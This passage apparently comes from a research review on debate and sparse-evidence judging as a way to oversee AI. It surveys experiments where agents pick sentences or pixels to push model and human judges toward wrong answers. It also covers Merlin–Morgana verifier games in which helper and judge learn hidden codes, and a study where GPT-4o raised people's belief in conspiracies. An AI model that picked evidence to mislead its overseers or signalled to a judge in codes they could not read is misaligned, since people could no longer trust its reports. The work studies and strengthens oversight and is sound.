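That may be part of the explanation, but the choice of pixels could also reveal the first network's answer. A ResNet20 trained on pixels chosen for a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, up from 92.5% on whole pictures and almost the same as the ResNet18's own score. With pixels chosen for a ResNet20, the other two networks scored only about 92.5%. Accuracy depended mostly on which network the program used to choose the pixels, and hardly at all on which network learned from them.

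Arthur, the judge in the game with boats and islands, learned to read a piece of sea as code for "boat". A *protocol-trained judge*, which learns from the fragments that debaters or a consultant select, could pick up a similar code. Its accuracy would then depend on them continuing to follow the code.

The alternative is a *frozen judge*, which learns from random fragments and then stays unchanged while others select evidence to mislead it. Carter and colleagues also trained networks on random pixels, and these scored 50% to 54% on new random sets of 5% of the pixels. This would be a sensible starting point for measuring how exploitable a model is, but the experiment didn't select pixels to mislead these networks.

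### A sentence for every answer

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) selected evidence for wrong answers as well as right ones. It used two collections of English reading exams for Chinese students. RACE questions have four possible answers and DREAM questions have three. Teachers had written the wrong answers to be plausible, so the passages often contained something that seemed to support them.

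The judge was a model that had learned to answer these questions from whole passages. Each possible answer had its own *evidence agent*, a program that looked for the sentence most likely to make the judge choose that answer:

chosen sentence = the *s* that maximizes P(judge picks the agent's answer | question, options, *s*)

A *search agent* tries every sentence on the judge and keeps the one that works best. If it can choose several, it adds them one at a time, each time picking the one that works best with those already chosen. A *learned agent* is a separate model trained on the judge's reactions to predict the effect of each sentence without trying it. Perez and colleagues trained three kinds, which predicted the judge's probability for the answer, the change in that probability, or the search agent's choice.

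Online workers then saw a question, the possible answers and one sentence. The researchers used 100 questions from each collection and gathered five responses for each answer that an agent supported. This is how often people chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support:

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
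| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| People | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Search agent, word-matching judge | 71.4% | 26.9% | 75.2% | 27.6% |
| Search agent, small BERT judge | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Search agent, large BERT judge | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
| Learned agent, predicts probability | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

(BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The learned agent in the table predicted the reactions of the small version.)

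Without seeing any sentence from the passage, people got more than half of the RACE questions right and chose each wrong answer 15.8% of the time on average. That rose to 31.1% when they saw one sentence the learned agent had picked to support the wrong answer. The agent was about as good at supporting wrong answers as people who picked sentences for the same purpose, and possibly better on DREAM. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

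Right answers were still easier to support than wrong ones. On RACE, a sentence the learned agent chose added 22 points to the right answer and 15 points to a wrong one.

These figures aren't enough to calculate people's exploitability. The 31.1% is the share who chose one particular wrong answer, and they could have switched to it from the right answer or from another wrong one. Accuracy would have fallen by about 15 points if they all switched from the right answer, but wouldn't have changed if they all switched from other wrong answers. The calculation also requires knowing how people do with a random sentence, which the experiment didn't test.

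### What made the sentences work on people

The sentences also worked on judge models the agents hadn't targeted. When two of the learned agents chose the sentence, these models picked the supported RACE answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence. People picked it 41% of the time with one agent and 42% with the other. Every agent was most convincing to the judge it had targeted.

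On RACE, people chose the supported answer 42.0% of the time when the learned agent picked the sentence and 38.4% when a search agent did, although both had targeted the same judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge for no good reason. In one example, a question about the former name of a Chinese tower, the search agents for two false names each found a sentence that convinced the model but did not support the name.

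A learned agent would have trouble predicting an oddity like that. It was best at predicting sentences that strongly affected the judge, and people also tended to find those sentences convincing. A debater that has to guess how a model judge will react may therefore be better at misleading people than one that can test every fragment on the judge. The evidence is modest, because the learned agent had no such advantage on DREAM, where it had about a fourteenth as much training data.

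Perez and colleagues also showed people the four sentences together, one chosen by each agent. One question was what causes many big fires. When people saw only one of the sentences, they picked the answer it supported, even if it was wrong, but when they saw all four, they correctly picked carelessness.

Across all questions, people who saw the agents' sentences together were right 66% to 73% of the time on RACE and 70% to 84% on DREAM, depending on the type of agent. They read about a fifth of the sentences. With whole passages, people scored 82% and 93%. When a program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without favoring any answer, people scored 70% and 79%. Competition made the one-sided selections much less harmful, but it wasn't clearly better than neutral selection. Later debates over written passages add arguments to the quotations.

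### Newer models

All these models are old. The large version of BERT answered 69.4% of RACE questions correctly when it had the whole passage, while the estimated ceiling for people was 94.5%. Carter and colleagues did include one example from a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, which also remained confident with only a small subset of pixels.

Two recent papers study parts of this question. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) examines how strongly vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL-32B still support a correct "yes" when researchers alter the visual input. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) covers about a third of each picture in one of three positions and compares how this changes the descriptions given by models and by 60 people. The comparison can show whether people and models depend on different regions, but no program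 chose the masks to convince either group.

With text, true evidence that misleads one current model often misleads others. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini turn true reports about news events into posts that hinted at a rumor without stating it. Twelve of the 14 models they tested accepted more than 65% of the rumors. In one case, posts about a café siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. However, GPT-4.1-mini also wrote and ordered the posts, so the result combines the effects of selection and presentation. The judges were also all models.

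Models don't necessarily leave out facts just because they have a goal. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six true facts, three favorable and three unfavorable, and asked for a summary that would help an institution get what it wanted. The models still included 98.5% of the unfavorable facts, but they put favorable facts earlier and described the evidence in more flattering terms. However, they had room for all six facts, unlike a debater who can reveal only one.

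The best recent evidence about people comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. When the model argued for the theory without restrictions, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, belief still rose by 4.55 points. The effect was smaller partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in some conversations, and some of these reduced belief. When it did argue for the theory using only accurate claims, belief rose 64% as much as it had without restrictions.

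Under the same restriction, arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11 points, so accurate claims favored the truth here as they did in the reading exams. Despite the restriction, 5.9% of the claims made for the theories were false. The model could also choose its wording and reply to objections, which isn't possible with a single quoted sentence.

### Why sentences may transfer better than pixels

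In the two main experiments, Carter and colleagues counted how often people recognized an object from pixels that supported the right answer, while Perez and colleagues counted how often people chose whichever answer a sentence supported. Despite this difference in measures, a sentence chosen for a model clearly influenced people, while pixels chosen for a model barely helped them. Neither experiment can show why, so the following explanations are conjecture.

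Sentences may transfer to people better than pixels do because a sentence means something on its own. If so, smaller pieces of text should also transfer badly, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from questions for as long as a model kept giving the same answer. For a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and the model became more confident in its correct answer. When people answered reading questions shortened this way, their scores, measured by overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7.

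Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between these shortened inputs and inputs cut at random to the same number of words, and people chose each about equally often. This wasn't quite a test of selected evidence, because the deletions damaged the question and left the passage intact. But the result does suggest that the difference between pixels and sentences isn't simply a difference between images and text.

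The number of possible selections may also matter. An average RACE passage has about 18 sentences, so an agent choosing one has about 18 options. There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024. A program that tries a tiny fraction of them still has far more chances than that agent to find a selection that works on one network but not on other networks or people.

People and language models may also share some habits when they judge text. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested, except GPT-4, preferred paragraphs that closely resembled the question. People may also prefer a sentence that is obviously about the question. But that preference can't explain all the results, because on DREAM, sentences chosen by word matching didn't make people more likely to pick wrong answers, while several of those chosen with BERT did.

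Squares of a photograph fall between these two cases. A square can show an ear or a collar, so it may mean something by itself, but there are millions of ways to choose four of them. If meaning matters more, squares chosen to mislead a model should often mislead people as well. If the number of options matters more, a search through all those combinations would mostly find weaknesses that people don't share. The earlier experiment with nearly identical crops suggests the second possibility, because the crops were connected pieces of a photograph and still confused the network much more than people.

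## What theory says about a judge who sees only selected evidence

A judge who knows that an interested party chose the evidence should trust it less. Simple mathematical models show how much less, and which rules would let a judge learn more from the same number of fragments.

### A picture with six cells

Suppose a hidden picture of six cells shows either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Each cell looks cat-like or dog-like. In a picture of a cat, each cell is cat-like with probability 2/3, independently of the others. In a picture of a dog, the probability is 1/3. The judge sees two cells, and both are cat-like.

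If chance picked the cells, the probability of a cat is

(2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 80%

Now suppose that a consultant arguing for "cat" picked them, and uncovers two cat-like cells whenever the picture has them. The judge then learns only that the picture contains at least two cat-like cells. That is true of 716/729 of cat pictures (98%) and 473/729 of dog pictures (65%), so the probability of a cat is

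716 / (716 + 473) = 716/1189 ≈ 60%

A judge who ignores the selection is therefore overconfident by 20 points.

Here is how often the judge would be right in different versions of this game. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, and anyone who runs out of favorable cells has to uncover unfavorable ones.

| Cells the judge sees | How the judge decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two random cells | Majority | 66.7% |
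| Two from a consultant | Majority, ignoring the selection | 60.5% |
| Two from a consultant | Sides with the consultant only if both cells are favorable | 66.7% |
| Two from each debater | Majority | 66.7% |
| Four random cells | Majority | 74.1% |
| All six | Majority | 79.0% |

(Another coin flip breaks any tie.)

The averages for the consultant combine very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. When the consultant defends the wrong answer, a judge who ignores the selection is right only 22% of the time, and a judge who allows for it is right 35% of the time. Measured against judging from two random cells, their exploitability is 45 and 32 points. Two favorable cells still weakly favor the consultant's answer even after allowing for the selection, so the second judge also has to accept it and is often wrong.

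With two debaters, the judge sees four cells but does no better than with two random ones. If the picture has two, three or four cat-like cells, each debater can find two favorable cells, and the judge sees a tie. This happens 63% of the time. A random sample roughly preserves the proportion of cat-like cells in the whole picture, which is the information the judge needs, while the debaters hide it by making most pictures look evenly balanced.

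Selection can help when some cells are much more informative than others. Suppose one cell shows the animal's face and settles the question, while the other five show only grass. Four random cells include the face two times in three, so the judge would be right 83% of the time, counting lucky guesses. In a debate, the honest debater always uncovers the face, so the judge is always right. Real photographs probably fall between these two cases, and the result depends largely on whether the honest debater can find a fragment as decisive as the face.

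Even without an opponent, selection can help a judge who expects it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) studied a researcher who takes several measurements and reports only the highest. Each measurement equals the true value plus random noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A judge who knows there were ten can subtract 1.54 to get a more precise estimate than one random measurement would give.

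With exponential noise, which produces extreme high values more often, selecting the highest measurement raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24, so selection hurts the judge. Uncertainty about how many measurements the researcher took also tends to hurt. A judge in a sparse-evidence debate faces similar uncertainty, because it is hard to know how many misleading fragments a debater could choose from.

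### Five facts and two debaters

In the six-cell game, the judge treated every cell alike. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) showed in *Debates and Decisions* that a judge can often do better by announcing a rule that treats equally informative facts differently.

In one model, five facts each favor one of two debaters, and the debater favored by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts, but they can't lie, and each can show only facts in their own favor. The judge would always decide correctly after seeing three facts from one side, but there is only time for two facts in total. The judge announces in advance which combinations of facts will win, and the debaters choose what to show accordingly.

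There are 32 ways the five facts can turn out. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives the fewest wrong decisions across all of them, under three procedures:

| Procedure | Fewest wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two facts | 4 |
| Both show one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One shows a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 |

For comparison, a judge who saw two random facts would be wrong in 10 of the 32 cases on average. A judge who let a single speaker win with any two favorable facts would also be wrong in 10, because exactly two facts are favorable in 10 of the cases.

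The best rule for a single speaker divides the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requires the two facts the speaker presents to come from the same group. Anyone with three favorable facts has at least two in one group, so a speaker who deserves to win always can. Someone with only two favorable facts wins only if both are in the same group, as they are in four of the ten possible pairs.

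When the debaters take turns, this rule gives only three wrong decisions:

| Fact the first debater shows | Replies that win for the second debater | Facts the first debater needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or fact 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or fact 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or fact 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Suppose the first debater shows fact 2. Under this rule, the first debater then wins only if facts 3 and 5 are also favorable. The second debater knows all the facts and will show 3 or 5 if either favors the second side. If the second debater shows something else, the judge can conclude that the first debater has facts 2, 3 and 5, a majority, after seeing only one of them. The rule gives the wrong result in three cases. The first debater wins with only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and loses with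 exactly facts 1, 3 and 5.

Simultaneous debate loses this advantage because neither debater can respond to the other. Under the best rule that Glazer and Rubinstein give for it, in ten cases neither side has a fact that is sure to win. The debaters then have to choose their facts unpredictably, and the decision is wrong half the time, which makes five wrong decisions on average.

Under the rule for taking turns, fact 3 is a losing reply to fact 1, and fact 1 is also a losing reply to fact 3. The decision therefore depends on which of the two is shown first, even though all the facts matter equally. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule contains a pair like this. A reply's force depends on what it answers, because it also gives the judge information about the replies that the debater passed over. If the first debater shows fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the judge learns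 that the second debater didn't have fact 2.

People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In a similar question about television schedules, 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's report was a better reply to Tuesday's than Thursday's was. A debater who skips the nearest example seems to be admitting that it is unfavorable. But the survey didn't test whether judges would find these replies more convincing.

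This intuition is much cruder than the best rule. A judge could require a debater to answer an East Asian city with another East Asian city, and any other city with one from outside East Asia. This is the best turn-taking rule that uses only this distinction, but it leads to seven wrong decisions. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group leads to only four. Debate is therefore better only if the judge can follow a complicated rule.

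### Letting debaters make claims

All these rules assume that debaters can only show evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which debaters can also make claims that might be false, and the judge never decides wrongly. The first debater names three facts as favorable, and the second wins only by showing that one of them isn't, so the judge needs to see at most one fact.

The same idea works for the picture with six cells. The debater for "cat" names four cells as cat-like, and the opponent can uncover one of them to prove the claim wrong. If the opponent can't disprove it, the judge answers "cat". With only one cell uncovered, the judge reaches 79.0% accuracy, the same as seeing the whole picture. Seeing four random cells gives only 74.1%.

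Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, extended this reasoning to long computations. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other either accepts them all or points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has *s* simple steps, each combining two earlier bits, the judge has to read at most

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits

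The logarithm is the number of bits the judge reads to learn which step the opponent pointed to, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, the total is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that when the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂(*n*) bits.

These results assume that the honest debater catches every error, that the judge never misreads the disputed step, and that the question breaks down into small steps with definite answers. Whether a patch of fur is "cat-like" hardly breaks down that way. Still, the results suggest that the number of fragments may matter less than whether debaters can make claims about the hidden part and challenge each other's claims. An experiment in which debaters can only reveal squares, without saying anything about them, tests a much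 weaker form of debate.

### A helper and an adversary

The game with the helper Merlin, the adversary Morgana and the judge Arthur takes a different approach, because Arthur sees only one party's selection at a time. Wäldchen and colleagues wanted to know when Arthur's success proves that Merlin's fragments really are informative. They measure that success in two ways:

- *Completeness* is the probability that Arthur answers correctly when Merlin chooses the fragment.
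- *Soundness* is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong answer. A correct answer and "don't know" both count.

The *precision* of a fragment taken from a picture of a boat is the share of boats among all the pictures that contain that fragment. When boats and islands are equally common, a fragment with 50% precision is worthless as evidence, and one with 100% precision proves that the picture shows a boat.

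High completeness and soundness usually require high precision, but not always. In one example, 14 pictures are divided into two classes of seven. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish and the seventh shows six kinds of fruit. In the second, six pictures each show one of those fruits and the seventh shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so any one of them has a precision of only 50%. But if Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever possible, Arthur can learn this code and classify 12 of the 14 pictures correctly. Morgana can exploit the code only on the two pictures that show six items.

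Wäldchen and colleagues call this pattern *asymmetric feature correlation*. It occurs when a set of fragments is spread over many pictures in one class and packed into a few in the other. They measure it with a number, κ, which is 6 in this example. Their guarantee is

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here ε_c is the share of pictures Arthur gets wrong when Merlin chooses the fragments, and ε_s is the share on which Morgana fools him, each taken from the class where it is higher. α measures Morgana's skill at finding convincing fragments relative to Merlin's, and *B* is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one.

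Suppose both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally common, and Morgana is as skilled as Merlin. With κ = 1, Merlin's fragments have an average precision of at least 90%. This guaranteed minimum falls to 71% with κ = 6 and 44% with κ = 20. A guarantee of 44% is useless because even an uninformative fragment has a precision of 50%.

Nobody knows how to measure κ for ordinary photographs. It can't exceed the number of possible fragments in a picture, but a 16 by 16 grid has about 175 million possible fragments of four squares. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) offers some reassurance by showing that finding the best set of uninformative fragments for such a code is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no fast method can always find that set. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and Wäldchen warns that the result doesn't rule out such codes in practice.

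Small experiments support the basic idea. Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to train an Arthur to accept only men, and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin signaled sex by sending the education entry for men and the working-hours entry for women. When the researchers required at least 90% soundness, Merlin had to reveal sex openly. When they increased the penalty for doing so, Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

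They also compared the guarantee with the measured precision of fragments from handwritten digits. The two were close for large fragments, but the guarantee was much weaker for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. The guarantee is thus least useful when the judge sees very little, as in a sparse-evidence debate.

It also does not carry over to debate in general, where Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's fragments together. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a case where Merlin and Arthur can use a code that always identifies the correct class, even though no fragment alone indicates the class. Each image is represented by a pair of numbers. One class contains pairs such as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the other contains pairs such as (3, 2) and (5, 4), arranged so that every number appears once in each class. Merlin always sends the smaller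 number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest total that fits everything he has seen. If the true pair is (3, 4), Merlin sends 3, which fits both (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4). Morgana can send only 3 or 4, and neither changes his answer.

High accuracy in a debate therefore doesn't prove that the winning fragments would mean anything to somebody who hadn't learned the code.

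### From pixels to concepts

The original game is hard to scale up to large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* moves it from pixels to concepts. A separate model first scores each photograph on a long list of words and phrases, such as those that might describe a coffee mug. Merlin and Morgana then each choose 32 of these scores to show Arthur. Here is how this compares with a version that uses pixels:

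| Photographs | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, pixels | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 96.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The pixel version shows why soundness isn't enough by itself, since an Arthur who always says "don't know" has perfect soundness and zero completeness. The concept version does well on both, but its soundness was measured only against the Morgana in the experiment, and a stronger one might fool Arthur more often. *Neural Concept Verifier* also treats the guarantee as motivation and doesn't calculate it for these photographs, because κ and α can't generally be estimated from data.

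The concept version also has an advantage because a model computes its scores from the whole photograph, so Arthur gets 32 summaries of the picture rather than 32 pieces of it.

### What a judge gains by saying "don't know"

In the six-cell debate, a judge who has to answer is right 66.7% of the time. A judge who can say "don't know" to every tie still answers for 37% of the pictures, and is right on 95% of those. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the 66.7% combines guesses on ties with answers where the evidence favors one side.

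Language models can learn to abstain in a similar way. *Bounding Hallucinations* (2025) trains a model to answer questions from documents that either Merlin or Morgana prepared. The model learns to answer when the document supports an answer and to decline when it doesn't. Parcalabescu, summarizing the work, reports that Morgana cuts out the relevant evidence and that wrong answers based on insufficient documents fell by up to 35 percentage points across five sets of questions.

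Abstaining can do harm that soundness doesn't measure. Morgana gains nothing when Arthur says "don't know", but a real adversary might be satisfied with that. A company that wants to avoid a safety recall, for example, may only need to keep the regulator uncertain. Selected evidence can easily keep a judge uncertain, as the ties in the six-cell debate show. An experiment that lets judges abstain should therefore report how often they answer as well as how often they are right.

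### What the models expect of a judge

The models ask for different abilities, and an untrained person probably lacks several of them.

| Model | What the judge has to do | Where an untrained person may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Six cells | Know how informative each cell is and how the parties chose what to show | May treat chosen cells as a random sample |
| Five facts | Follow an announced rule, even when it treats equal facts differently | May simply count the facts on each side |
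| Claims and challenges | Accept a claim because an able opponent failed to refute it | May want to see direct evidence, or believe a claim that was refuted |
| Merlin and Morgana | Learn from many helpful and hostile selections, and abstain when unsure | Has had no such practice, and may prefer to guess |

The assumption about selection seems the most likely to fail. To get from 80% to 60% in the six-cell game, a person has to imagine all the pictures in which the consultant could have found two cat-like cells. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on Di Tillio and colleagues' theory, the people who selected evidence behaved as predicted, but those who evaluated it departed significantly from the predictions.

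The five-fact model also works only if the debaters know the judge's rule and use it perfectly. If the second debater overlooks a winning reply, the judge will treat the silence as a concession and may decide wrongly. People who interpret silence this way could be easier to mislead when the honest debater is weak.

Model judges don't automatically meet these assumptions either. A frozen judge, trained on random fragments, would give the 80% answer. A protocol-trained judge could learn to give the 60% answer without reasoning explicitly about the consultant, because "cat" was correct 60% of the time when it saw two cat-like cells. But 60% is right only if the consultant keeps selecting cells in the same way. If the consultant began to show two cat-like cells only when the picture had exactly two, the probability of a cat would fall to 20%, but the judge would still answer "cat".

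## How people judge selectively disclosed facts in laboratory games

Economists pay people to play a simple game that tests whether they allow for selection. A *sender* sees some facts, such as the numbers on a few cards, and can show some of them to a *receiver*. The sender can't change the numbers but earns more if the receiver believes, for example, that they are high. The receiver earns more for judging them accurately. Since anyone can read a number on a card, receivers who judge wrongly have probably misjudged why the sender showed that card and not another.

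### What silence means

In one version, the sender has a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, and the sender earns more for a higher guess. In theory, a sender with a 5 would reveal it, so silence would mean 4 at most. A sender with a 4 would then reveal it too, and so on down to 1. A receiver who hears nothing should therefore guess 1.

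In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a similar game with 60 people and gave another 60 a version with two secret numbers that the sender could reveal separately. The researchers expected receivers to become more suspicious when they saw one number next to the words "No message". Everyone played 50 rounds without feedback.

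| | One secret number | Two secret numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How often senders revealed a 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| How often senders revealed a 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| How often senders revealed a 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Receivers' average guess about a hidden number | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Overestimate | 0.46 | 0.71 |

(The average hidden numbers and the overestimates follow from the published counts.)

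A receiver who ignored the selection would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Receivers moved about 62% of the way from 3 to the correct average when there was one secret number, but only about 37% when there were two, so the comparison that was supposed to make them suspicious didn't help.

With two numbers, senders revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5%. They expected an average guess of 1.97 if they revealed neither number, but only 1.75 for the hidden number if they revealed the other. Receivers were less suspicious than senders expected. Senders who revealed a 2 got an average guess of 2.15, while hidden numbers got 2.58. Receivers therefore saw more bad news than they would have if senders had known how trusting receivers were. A debater who practiced against real judges would probably learn to hide more.

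### One card out of two

In a debate, people usually both hear claims and see evidence. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) studied this combination with 540 people in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*. The sender had two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned one for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. A good hand totaled at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others.

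Some receivers had only the sender's word. Others saw one of the two cards, which either they or the sender chose.

| Card the receiver saw | Total needed | Receivers' accuracy | Best result in theory | Best reply to these senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Receiver's choice | 11 | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| Sender's choice | 11 | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| None | 9 | 64% | 66% | 72% |
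| Receiver's choice | 9 | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| Sender's choice | 9 | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The "best result in theory" is the highest accuracy receivers could reach if both sides played as well as possible against each other. The last column gives the accuracy they could have reached against the senders they actually met, some of whom were more honest than the theory predicts.

Seeing one card helped a lot, and who chose the card made no significant difference. When receivers chose, their best strategy was to check the higher of the two claims, but they did so only 65% of the time when the claims differed and added up to a good hand. Burdea and colleagues compare this to random auditing. The check caught a false claim in 30% of cases, and receivers then nearly always rejected the hand.

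When senders who chose which card to show claimed a good hand, they showed the higher card 96% of the time. Suppose a good hand must total at least 11 and the receiver sees a 6. If chance had picked the card, the hand would be good five times in nine (56%). If the 6 is the higher card, the hand is good only three times in eleven (27%), before taking the sender's claim into account. Receivers who saw a 6 that matched the claim accepted more than 40% of the time, although they would clearly have earned more by rejecting. Many didn't allow enough for the selection, though receivers weren't taking the card entirely at face value, since they should then have accepted nearly always.

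A sender with a bad hand is like a consultant defending a wrong answer. The average earnings imply that when senders chose the card and the total had to be 11, receivers accepted about 83% of good hands and 28% of bad ones, so they correctly rejected about 72% of bad hands. An ideal judge who saw one random card and heard no claims would correctly reject about 78%. By this rough comparison, selection lowered receivers' accuracy on bad hands by about 6 points, far less than the 32 to 45 points in the six-cell example.

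There are two reasons not to read too much into the small loss. A fifth of the senders with bad hands admitted it, which made the receivers' job easier. The others could choose from only two cards, so they often had nothing very misleading to show.

### When the sender's aim is unclear

The receivers in these games knew what the sender wanted. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) varied the sender's goal. Senders had two colored cards and could show both, one or neither, and the payoffs determined which hands they wanted the receiver to think they had.

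Receivers hardly ever believed in a hand that a visible card ruled out. Senders usually showed both cards when they gained from the truth and held back at least one when they gained from a false belief, so a withheld card was a warning sign.

Receivers did worse when the senders' incentives formed a cycle, as when each of two types of sender wants to be mistaken for the other. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet give the example of a phone company that may be about to start selling tablets. If it is, it wants its rival to think it isn't and not prepare, but if it isn't, it wants the rival to think it is and waste money preparing. The company's silence suggests that it is hiding something, but the rival can't tell whether that is a plan to sell tablets or the lack of one. A judge in a debate has an easier task, because each party openly defends one answer.

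### Numbers that don't come to mind

Receivers could misjudge the evidence because they misread the sender or because they don't think about the missing facts. Enke replaced the sender with a computer that selected the evidence by a rule participants had to understand before they could start.

The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three.

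In one task, the first number was 150. Participants who answered "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130, and the mean answer was 119. A comparison group who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number gave a mean answer of 110, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the first group's higher mean.

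Enke looked for the approach that best fitted each person's answers to eight such tasks. Of 224 people in three versions of the experiment, 51 (23%) took the visible numbers at face value, and about a third allowed almost fully for the hidden ones. Most of the rest fell in between or changed their approach from task to task. These groupings are approximate, because only about half the participants used the same approach on at least three tasks.

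Most people could make the correction. When Enke asked directly what a set of numbers drawn from above or below 100 would average, almost 80% got it right. People also ignored hidden numbers when the ones to hide were picked at random, so there was no bias to correct. Enke concludes that for many participants the hidden numbers didn't come to mind.

Participants neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even though they spent longer on the task. Some saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw four 130s. In both cases, any hidden number had to be a 70. Similarly, a judge struggling to work out what a patch of fur shows may have less attention left for what the other squares might contain.

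### What hints and feedback change

Enke gave some participants a one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show them. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the hidden numbers and 1 means taking the visible numbers at face value, the hint lowered the average from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. It probably reminded people who could already make the correction and did less for those who couldn't.

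Feedback had mixed results. Enke gave one group six extra tasks and told them the true average after each pair, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. Feedback made a large difference in the game with one secret number. Farina and Leccese note that senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment came close to revealing everything when players received continuous feedback and switched between the two roles.

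One possible reason is that Enke's participants learned the true average but never saw the hidden numbers, so someone who had guessed too high could blame bad luck. A receiver who guesses 3 after a silence and then learns that the number was 1 gets much clearer feedback. Yet Burdea and colleagues showed receivers both cards after every round and found only mild signs of learning over 30 rounds, so seeing the hidden facts isn't always enough.

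Experience without useful feedback can even make people more confident. In López-Pérez and colleagues' study, participants who didn't know the exact selection rule ignored the selection and grew more confident in their guesses as the experiment went on. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, people saw the estimates of two others who had received the same selected numbers, and mostly kept their own estimates.

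### Noticing what a debater passed over

People seem to notice some omissions when they think about how to answer an opponent. In Glazer and Rubinstein's survey, the most popular reply to bad news from Bangkok was good news from nearby Manila, and far fewer students chose Brussels. In a different group of 62 students, 78% chose Brussels when the bad news came from Amsterdam. The students thought the same evidence from Brussels made a stronger reply to bad news from a nearby city.

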